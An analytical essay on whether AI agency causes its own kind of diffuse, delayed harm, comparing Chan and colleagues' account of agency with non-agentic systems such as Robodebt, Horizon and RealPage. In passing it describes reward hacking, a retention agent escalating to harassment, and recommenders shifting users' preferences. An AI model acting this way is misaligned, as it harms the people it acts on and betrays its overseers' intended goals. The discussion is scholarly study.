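# Diffuse harms from non-agentic algorithms, and whether AI agency produces its own kind of harm

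## What is the claim that agency produces its own kind of harm?

Government agencies, banks, exam boards and social media companies use software to make or shape decisions about people, and researchers call the damage some of those decisions do algorithmic harm. Much of the software behind the well-known cases is simple, such as a formula, a rule for matching records or a program that predicts one number. AI agents are newer. A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out itself, for instance by searching the web, sending messages or making payments. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that agents will cause a distinctive kind of harm that is spread thinly over many people, slow to appear and hard to trace to a cause.

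Simple software has done harm that looks much the same. Suppose a welfare agency's program compares two sets of income records and sends out a debt notice wherever they disagree. If the comparison is faulty, thousands of people may get demands for money they do not owe. Each sees one letter, many assume the mistake is their own, and years may pass before anyone shows that the program is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked roughly this way. Now suppose a company hands its recruitment to an AI agent, which over several years comes to favour one group of applicants, and no rejected applicant can tell. Both systems hurt people slowly and leave little trace, yet the debt program has no aims and makes no plans. Does agency cause this kind of harm, or does something the two systems share?

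### Four characteristics of an agentic system

The claim in its best-known form comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper by 22 authors that lawyers as well as computer scientists still cite for its account of agency. The authors draw no line between agents and everything else. Agency in their sense is a matter of degree, and four characteristics raise it, particularly in combination:

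- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. A satnav that needs only a destination has more of it than a program that reads out a fixed list of turns.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions take effect with no human in between. A spam filter that deletes messages has more of it than one that flags them and leaves the deleting to the reader.
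- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective. A video site that shows whatever will keep people watching longest has more of it than a page that lists videos by date.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts a long way ahead. An electric car's route planner that stops to charge early, because the next charger lies beyond a mountain pass, has more of it than one that looks for the nearest charger when the battery runs low.

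Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their illustration. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and finds and chooses the papers itself, so the person no longer decides, and may not be able to decide, which papers to include. One characteristic of agency alone does not make a system very agentic. Many factory robots work for long stretches with no operator, but Chan and colleagues deny that these robots have agency, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

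Part of the idea comes from economics. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, such as an employer, delegates work to another, such as an employee, who has different information and incentives and chooses how to do the job. The 2023 paper puts people in the employer's place and the algorithmic system in the employee's. The paper makes no claim about machine consciousness, and it insists that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from the people who build and run it. It uses the word to counter a view it describes as common, that developers fully control what their systems do.

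Earlier writers on accountability had emphasized that a program can also escape its makers' control because it is faulty. They counted both coding errors and mistaken assumptions in a model's design as bugs, so the debt program above would qualify. Chan and colleagues treat agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs" and say that "unique and important harms" can result from it. A bug is a failure to do what the designers meant, whereas an agent can do harm while competently pursuing exactly the objective its designers gave it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to which one of the authors belonged, made the point more bluntly when it announced the paper in May 2023. It answered the question of whether AI systems are "just another tool" with "not when we give them agency!"

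### Systemic, delayed and diffuse harm

In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one that is pervasive in a society, and a delayed harm as one whose cause takes effect only after some time. They think such harms are harder to analyse than immediate ones and possibly more insidious, because systems that make low-stakes decisions can cause them. Each action looks unimportant, but together the actions can be destructive and the damage hard to repair.

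A year later, an overlapping group, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), added the word "diffuse" in *Visibility into AI Agents*. An impact is diffuse, roughly, if it is difficult to observe and is clearest across many cases taken together. They argue that delayed and diffuse impacts are hard to manage because someone may have to pay attention for a long time just to notice them.

Their example is an agent whose standing goal is to find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the final decision and then analyses how its hires perform. A bias in such an agent could be hard to spot and become deeply entrenched, and the worst effects might be visible only to someone who looked at the use of hiring agents across many companies.

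The paper gives separate reasons for delay and for diffuseness, and only the first depends on agency. It attributes delay to the long-horizon goals users give agents, and acting over a long horizon is part of the definition of agency. Diffuseness "may come from the widespread deployment of agents to automate complex processes", and widespread deployment is a matter of scale. A résumé-scoring program that plans nothing would do equally diffuse harm if enough companies bought it. Unlike that program, the hiring agent also judges the results of its own choices. If it rates its hires by the same biased standard it used to pick them, the company's records will seem to confirm that the choices were sound.

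The third feature of a harm is how hard it is to attribute. The 2024 paper addresses this through a remedy it calls visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It assesses identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Attribution requires finding out both which system caused a harm and which people or organizations must answer for it, and one can succeed where the other fails. For example, a person may know that a particular computer refused her loan and still find no one who will answer for the refusal. How a harm spreads over people, how late it shows and how hard it is to trace can together be called its profile.

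### What the authors concede

In their 2023 paper on harms from agentic systems, Chan and colleagues write that automated decision-making, in which an algorithm makes decisions or carries out a policy with no human intervening, "can often exhibit similar kinds of diffuse and long-term harms". They describe their work as a continuation of the earlier research on such systems, with two differences. They emphasize systems that receive a task without instructions on how to do it, and they look ahead to systems that act over long periods in open-ended settings, few of which had reached the public by 2023. Both differences concern the systems, and neither is a reason to think that the harms are of a different kind.

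The paper's two examples make the same concession. The first is social media, which people suspect of contributing to poor mental health, political polarisation and the spread of false news. The paper says that the evidence on many of these points is mixed, and that many of the harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons. It treats agency as an additional worry. Some platforms now use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and a system that learns to maximise someone's viewing over months has an incentive to change what that person likes or believes. The second example is a single rent-setting algorithm that, according to evidence from 2022, might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

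### The rent-setting case

The algorithm belonged to RealPage, a Texas software company. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica investigated the company's role in setting rents, and legal experts warned that landlords who used the algorithm might end up acting like a cartel. Renters then brought a series of class actions against RealPage and about fifty of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

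The Justice Department also sued RealPage, alleging that its software relied on confidential information shared by competing landlords and that some of its features served to limit rent decreases. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, train its models on such data only once it was at least twelve months old, model no area smaller than a state, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own suit continued (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims (Law360,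 *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

The renters' own cases ended in October 2026, when a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to class settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026).

A settlement leaves open how much the software raised rents and which renters paid more. If the allegations are right, the harm was very diffuse, because a renter sees one rent and can't know what it would otherwise have been. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. The software did have a goal of sorts, which was to manage landlords' revenue. But the complaint and the remedy were about shared data, limits on price cuts and meetings between competitors. Neither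 depended on the software making plans or finding its own way to a goal. Four years after the investigation, the renters had found someone to compensate them.

### How later papers restate the claim

Papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat the claim with very different force. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the safety and security of agents, is among the more careful. It describes the risks as "not exclusive to agentic systems", but much more severe and more likely to cascade in them. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document, a chatbot that reads it may produce misleading text, while an agent may run unauthorised code or leak private data. The survey also makes the larger claim that autonomy extends the risks in "qualitatively new ways". The example supports this only in part, because both systems have the same flaw and differ in how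 much they have permission to do.

Others hold that agency changes the kind of harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, says that agents change "the diversity and the nature of harms", chiefly because steps that are harmless one by one can be harmful in sequence, as when someone synthesises an illegal drug. According to *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), the risks of bias and unclear accountability become "systemic rather than incidental" once agents are in real use. That contrast is hard to reconcile with earlier research, which had documented systemic bias in hiring, health care and policing software for years before anyone deployed an agent in those fields.

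*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that set agents apart: they act over many steps, use outside systems, run for long stretches between human checks, interact with other agents, and meet situations their designers did not foresee. Over many steps, the paper says, errors compound and drift from the intended goal in ways that "single-inference models cannot", meaning models that give one output for one input. That is true of the model alone, but not necessarily of the office that uses it. If a debt program's faulty figure goes into a person's file and the next decision relies on that file, the error compounds without any agent. The paper also gives, as an example of a failure, harm by an agent for which no liable party can be identified. It rates this failure as high in severity, and describes such ratings as the authors' own illustrative judgements.

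*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the firmest claim about attribution. It argues that harm arises from long chains of steps spread across developers, platforms and deployers, and that auditing the components separately cannot reconstruct how it happened. It also argues that existing accountability methods assume bounded decisions and inspectable systems, an assumption that agents make obsolete. That assumption may not have held well before agents either. British courts convicted sub-postmasters on figures from an accounting program that was not an agent and that the defendants could not in practice inspect.

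In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), a group of lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, separate causes that the other papers tend to treat as one. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. Solution autonomy makes an agent's conduct unpredictable, and they argue that this weakens human control enough to break the causal link a regulator needs to attribute harm to a specific person. They add a difficulty that does not depend on agency. An AI product usually passes from a developer through one or more firms that adapt it before it reaches the user, each of them knows only part of the risk, and commercial secrecy keeps them from combining what they know. Bought-in software of any kind can raise this problem. Reed and colleagues also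 accept that where an AI system only recommends, the staff who are supposed to decide may end up rubber-stamping its output, so a system whose impact is indirect on paper can be fairly direct in practice.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that agency produces its own kind of harm can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The exclusive version of the claim is that only agentic systems produce harms that are diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute. One well-documented case of such harm from a system with little agency would refute it. The rent-setting software is already evidence against it, and Robodebt, credit scoring and the sub-postmasters' accounting program are possible counterexamples with even less agency. Chan and colleagues themselves abandoned the exclusive version when they wrote about automated decision-making. Hardly anyone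 defends it explicitly, although claims that use the words "cannot" and "obsolete" come close.

The graded version is that more agency makes the profile more likely or more severe, other things being equal. A list of harmful simple programs can't refute this. Testing it requires comparing systems that do the same job at the same scale for the same sort of organisation but differ in agency. These comparisons need a way of measuring agency, which Chan and colleagues listed in 2023 as work still to be done.

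*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) analysed 1,213 reported harms or near harms from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, to see how often someone or something stopped the system responsible. Two language models classified each case independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. The system was stopped in 18 per cent of the 883 cases without agency, 23 per cent of the 210 cases where software assisted a human decision, and 32 per cent of the 120 agentic cases. These figures do not settle much, but if agents' harms were generally harder to notice and trace, one would expect the opposite order.

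But the figures measure stopping, which is only loosely related to a harm's profile, and the agentic group is poorly suited to this comparison. It includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of its 120 cases involved physical harm, which people tend to notice at once. The database also includes only reported cases, so the quiet harms at issue are the ones most likely to be missing. Perez warns that degree of agency is the least reliable of his classifications. This evidence neither confirms nor seriously challenges the graded version.

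The mechanism version says that agency adds causes of harm that non-agentic systems lack, whatever form the harm takes. The 2023 claim about bugs belongs here, as does an example in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), in which a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that insistent, guilt-laden messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates to harassment, which no one told it to do. The harm is neither diffuse nor delayed, because the recipient sees it in each message, though she may not know whose agent is writing to her.

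Evidence for the mechanism version therefore has to show how a harm came about. Chan and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of success that its designers gave it. In one boat-racing game, the system learned to circle indefinitely for points and never finished the race. They also cite research in which larger models or longer training abruptly increased such behaviour. Software with very little agency going wrong in the same way would count against the mechanism version, and a social media feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks is an obvious place to look for this.

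## Which of these systems count as non-agentic?

Robodebt is a counterexample to the claim that only agents cause diffuse and delayed harm, but only if it was not an agent. The same condition applies to every other proposed counterexample, and some are harder to classify than a debt calculation. A social media feed, for example, learns from its users and selects what they see next.

Three of these systems follow rules that people wrote out in full. The Robodebt rule took a welfare recipient's income for the year, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Horizon is the accounting software that Britain's Post Office supplied to its branches and relied on when it prosecuted sub-postmasters. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, England's exam regulator set grades with a formula that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each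 school's past results. A credit score is slightly more complicated, because modellers derive it statistically from the records of past borrowers.

Chan and colleagues give no scale for their four characteristics of agency, so the scores below are judgements. For comparison, the scores also cover a recommender that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term use, and a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account.

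| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt income-matching rule | Low: officials laid down every step | High: debt notices went out with little human checking | Low: it compared two figures and optimised nothing | Low: it made no decision with a later one in view |
| Horizon accounting software | Low: programmers wrote the bookkeeping rules | Low to medium: it reported shortfalls, and Post Office staff pursued the money | Low: it kept records and had no target | Low: it carried balances forward but chose nothing |
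| Credit score | Low to medium: people choose the inputs, and a statistical fit sets the weights | Medium: lenders set the cut-off, but often apply it automatically | Low to medium: the fit minimises errors in predicting default | Low to medium: it plans nothing but predicts repayment well ahead |
| 2020 exam formula | Low: the regulator fixed the method in advance | High: outside small classes, the result usually became the pupil's grade | Low to medium: it matched a target spread of grades by fixed steps | Low: it calculated each set of grades once |
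| Feed ranker that predicts the next click | Medium: it learns from data which posts attract clicks | High: nobody checks a feed before the user sees it | Medium: it puts the likeliest clicks first | Low: nothing after the next click counts |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term use | High: it finds its own strategy by trial and error | High: nobody checks its choices one by one | High: training rewards a measurable amount of use | High: it can give up a click now for more use later |
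| Language-model agent with tools | High: the user states a task and the agent picks the steps | Medium to high: it depends on whether a person must approve each action | High: it works towards the task, though often without a numerical target | Medium to high: later steps depend on earlier ones |

Robodebt's high score for directness gives a defender of the claim some support. Chan and colleagues deny that factory robots have agency partly because the robots' effects stay inside the factory, and that reason doesn't apply to Robodebt, whose demands reached people all over Australia. Robodebt still belongs at the low end because of the other scores in its row. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues summarize agency as pursuing distant goals by direct action, without much supervision or instruction. The debt rule acted directly, but officials had specified exactly how, and it had no long-term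 goal.

The credit score gets part of its mark for long-term planning because the 2023 definition covers long-range prediction as well as planning. A program that forecasts a loan default two years away therefore scores above zero, although it does no planning.

A language model's place on the scale depends on its scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, planning routines and tools that let it pursue a goal. The 2024 paper does not count language models as agents on their own, but says they become more agentic with scaffolding. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise profiles ChatGPT 3.5 as a stand-alone chat program separately from Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools.

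Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a threshold as well as a scale. To count as an agent, a system must at least have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. The Robodebt rule meets only the first requirement. Horizon kept a running record but pursued no goals. The click ranker optimises without planning, and Bent explicitly says that optimisation is not enough. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment instead of fixed optimisation targets, which, read literally, might exclude even the recommender trained for long-term use.

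### Does it help to treat the system as having goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach, the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Most people do this with a chess computer, because they can predict its moves far better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits. On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

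*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation assumes that the system pursues a particular goal well, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with equal odds on the two families, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each. If that probability is A under the agent family and D under the device family, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D). In the ideal version, simpler explanations within each family carry more weight.

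They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was roughly 900 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It counted as a device when it ran in circles, and also when it turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls.

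Robodebt resembles the wall-follower. Its arithmetic predicts the demands it sent, including the wrong ones, whereas a goal of recovering overpaid benefits would predict no demands to people who had been paid correctly.

The exam formula is harder to classify. Orseau and colleagues use Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described about as simply by a rule ("if it's too cold, start heating") as by a goal ("keep the room near this temperature"). Similarly, the goal "keep each school's grades in line with its past results, in the order the teachers gave" predicts the grades nearly as well as the method itself does.

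The agent explanation works much better for a feed ranker. The ranker may have millions of weights that mean nothing to a reader, whereas "it shows people what they are likely to click" is short and usually right. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" describes it much more simply than a list of its weights.

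The calculation gives the probability that something is an agent, not how strongly it pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures that strength by comparing how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising some goal predicts its choices with how well random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes there 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The highest possible score rises with the number of options, so the raw scores can't be used to rank a yes-or-no debt rule against a program that orders thousands of posts.

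### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method might wrongly classify it as an agent. They add that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't describe them more briefly than a plain list. This objection weakens the verdict on Robodebt if its output is reduced to "debt" or "no debt".

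"Discovering Agents" treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. To apply the test, a researcher changes how actions lead to outcomes and checks whether the system's decision rule changes. In the paper's example, the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and the mouse heads right. If the odds are reversed and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts heading left.

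A thermostat by itself does not count as an agent for Kenton and colleagues, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program once its weights are frozen.

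The debt rule also fails the test, because even if its demands had stopped bringing in money, it would have kept issuing them until an official intervened. The exam formula would have produced the same grades whatever universities did with them.

A frozen feed ranker fails this test, although the intentional stance would count it as an agent. If the company retrains it every night on the previous day's clicks, the ranker and its retraining together pass, because when users grow tired of celebrity gossip, the next day's ranker shows them less of it. Kenton and colleagues analyse a recommender of this kind, which optimises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier work had judged that design safe because it did not optimise the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the model comes from past click data, the system adapts to the way its recommendations change people,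 and can therefore be said to influence them in a goal-directed way.

A credit score gets mixed answers for a different reason. A simple one is easy to describe as a device, since it adds up points for a handful of facts about the borrower. But lenders rebuild their scores when repayment patterns change, so a credit score might pass the causal test if the rebuilding is included.

### One-shot and long-horizon recommenders

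A one-shot recommender ranks posts by the next click, without accounting for how today's posts affect the user tomorrow. A long-horizon recommender is also rewarded for later use, so it can learn to show posts now that increase use next month. Experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) suggest that whether the one-shot kind is safely non-agentic depends on how engineers train it.

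One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The programs were trained to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should always have defected, and cooperation would show that they were seeking points in later rounds. Programs that learned by a plain method almost never cooperated.

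Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often appeared, even though each copy still learned only from its current reward. Copies that had cooperated were receiving the benefits by the time they were compared, so they tended to survive. Another standard method, Q-learning, went wrong even without an outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

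These problems were deliberately tiny, and they show what can happen rather than how often it happens on real platforms. Still, a company that tries out several one-shot rankers and keeps whichever gets the most use over a month is doing by hand something close to what the outer loop did. The ranker would look short-sighted from its training objective, but the selection would favour long-term effects that nobody had asked for. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) also considers this possibility for both designs. In simulation, it trained short-sighted and reinforcement-learning recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

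### Where does the system end?

Several of these verdicts depend on whether we count the process that made the system as part of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on choices like this. To call something an agent, one has to decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting, and they regard all four choices as arbitrary. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting has the goal of giving that setting. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, since their results depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model.

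*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of any system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept a similar conclusion about goals. They imagine a mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it runs. The mouse would look the same wandering at random as heading for the black hole, and whether it counts as having a goal depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

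Robodebt works as a counterexample even if this dispute isn't settled, because it counts as non-agentic wherever one reasonably draws the boundary. It adapts to its effects only if the system includes the officials who designed and ran it. The agent is then a government department, but the claim at issue concerns agency in machines. Retraining a feed ranker is different, because the part that adapts can itself be software that runs every night with no person deciding anything.

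On that standard, the Robodebt rule and Horizon are clear counterexamples, provided that their harms really were diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute. The exam formula is nearly as clear, since it could count as an agent only under the intentional stance, which could also count a thermostat as one. I think the credit score is slightly less clear because its weights come from data, although people choose its inputs and decide when to rebuild it.

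The feed ranker that predicts the next click is borderline. A version that engineers update occasionally is close to a credit score, while one that retrains itself daily and competes with rivals on long-term use is closer to the recommender trained by reinforcement learning. Users usually can't tell which kind they have, so harm from a feed is weak evidence against the exclusive version of the claim unless someone knows how the company trains the ranker. Such harm may be better evidence on the graded version, because a one-shot ranker and a long-horizon recommender can do the same job for the same users, with agency as the main difference between them.

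## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme harm so many people for more than four years?

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The department, which paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink, used the scheme to reclaim money from people it believed had understated their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up by a later government, found the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This rigidity fits the low agency scores above. Whether Robodebt refutes the exclusive version of the claim therefore depends on the harm, and on how long people took to see it and to answer for it.

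### How the scheme turned a tax record into a debt

Two Federal Court judges described the steps when they approved settlements of a class action by recipients. Justice Murphy (2021) did so in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, and Justice Beach (2026) did so in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

1. The department obtained the recipient's pay from the tax office's records.
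2. Its software spread that pay evenly over the period under review, so that a year's pay became 26 equal fortnightly amounts. This is income averaging.
3. The software compared the averaged amounts with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If they suggested an overpayment, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person did not supply enough information, the department declared a debt. It collected the money by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds, recovering sums from bank accounts and using private debt collectors.

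Australian benefits of this kind depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging is reliable only for someone whose pay hardly varies. For example, under a simplified, invented income test, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that. A fruit picker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She claims benefit only in the other 13, when she earns nothing, and truthfully reports no income.

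Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. Subtracting the A$150 leaves A$850, and half of that is A$425. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

Now suppose an office cleaner earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for 13 of those fortnights and reports no income. He really has been overpaid A$5,525.

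| | Fruit picker | Office cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on the annual tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual pay in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged pay in each fortnight on benefit | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Debt from averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |

The tax record is identical in the two cases, so a more careful calculation couldn't distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one. That takes evidence of when each earned the money, such as payslips. Peter Whiteford, an academic who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who works all summer and claims a student payment in term time is in the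 same position as the fruit picker.

A mismatch between two sets of records can be a good reason to investigate someone's case. Robodebt went wrong at the fourth step, where the department left the recipient to investigate and treated a missing or inadequate answer as proof of a debt. Normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but here the recipient had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips she had thrown away. Justice Murphy noted that many recipients were vulnerable and ill-equipped to challenge a debt, and that the government had far more resources and information than they did.

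In 2021 he declared that a debt decision was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data and the government had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. This was narrower than a ban on averaging, which might have been a reasonable estimate with such evidence. But the scheme used averaging in exactly the cases where the government had no such evidence.

### The people who received demands

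Both judges said the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) gave a higher figure of over 450,000 people with wrong or inflated debts.

Some of these people did owe something. The 2026 settlement includes a category for recipients whose debts the department recalculated without averaging, and who turned out to owe at least as much as it had taken from them. The settlement pays nothing to people who answered the first letter with their real income and received a debt based on that. Five of them objected, and one wrote of the "pain and anguish" suffered by people who had done nothing wrong. Justice Beach said he understood the point but approved the settlement.

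In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and he allowed a new group to join the class action for that reason. The group consists of people who suffered a recognised psychiatric illness because of the death of someone close to them. To receive compensation, they must show that the debt materially contributed to the death.

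This harm was diffuse only in that nobody could see the fault behind it from a single case. The losses themselves, such as A$11,500 or the death of a child, were obvious to the people who suffered them. But the fruit picker might suppose that she had filled in a form wrongly, or that Centrelink had mixed up her file. Only someone who compared many cases would find that one rule was producing wrong debts for people with uneven pay.

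Delay needs a similar qualification. A Robodebt notice could cause distress on the day it arrived, so that harm was not delayed in Chan and colleagues' sense, although official recognition came late.

### Who knew, and who set the warnings aside

Human Services paid the benefits and wanted to recover the money, while Social Services was responsible for policy and legislation. In late 2014, when Human Services first raised the idea, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers about it. They emphasised that the law was based on what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight, and were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy advisers also warned at the time that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The Royal Commission set this out in passages that Justice Beach quoted at length. Both the legal and the arithmetical defects were therefore documented at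 least six months before the scheme began.

In February 2015 Human Services sent its proposal to two ministers, with a note that Social Services thought the law would have to change. One of the two, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that left out any mention of averaging. In it they stated that no legislation was necessary and claimed that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. The Royal Commission called the last claim false. It also concluded that a reader without inside knowledge could not have learned from the document that the plan involved averaging.

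The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates corruption in government, later traced part of the reversal to Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services. According to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), he told two Social Services officers that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. The commission accepted that the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability. It also thought colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that legislation was not required, and it did not find that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee.

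Officials had little financial or political reason to reopen the question. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission described a pervasive sense of pressure passed down through management in both departments.

After the letters started going out, people who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the rule that had produced it kept producing others. According to Justice Beach, the government kept the scheme running despite these decisions and the legal advice, among other things.

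The scheme was also in the news by early 2017, when, according to the Royal Commission, its unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, responded with a media strategy that included using information about benefit recipients to discourage criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power.

An outside check failed in the same months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an investigation on his own initiative and asked Social Services for its advice on the scheme. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, left the 2014 legal advice out of its first response, on 23 February. In a second response a week later, she made three claims that, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, she knew to be misleading: that Human Services had revised its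 plans for averaging, that Social Services therefore no longer thought the law needed to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's eventual report had been obtained by deception.

The scheme ran for another two and a half years. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns with her department's chief lawyer about whether it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* lists this among the events the commission investigated. The scheme ended in November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, had taken her own case to the Federal Court. According to AUSPUBLAW, the court made orders, agreed to by both sides, declaring the decisions irrational and therefore unlawful.

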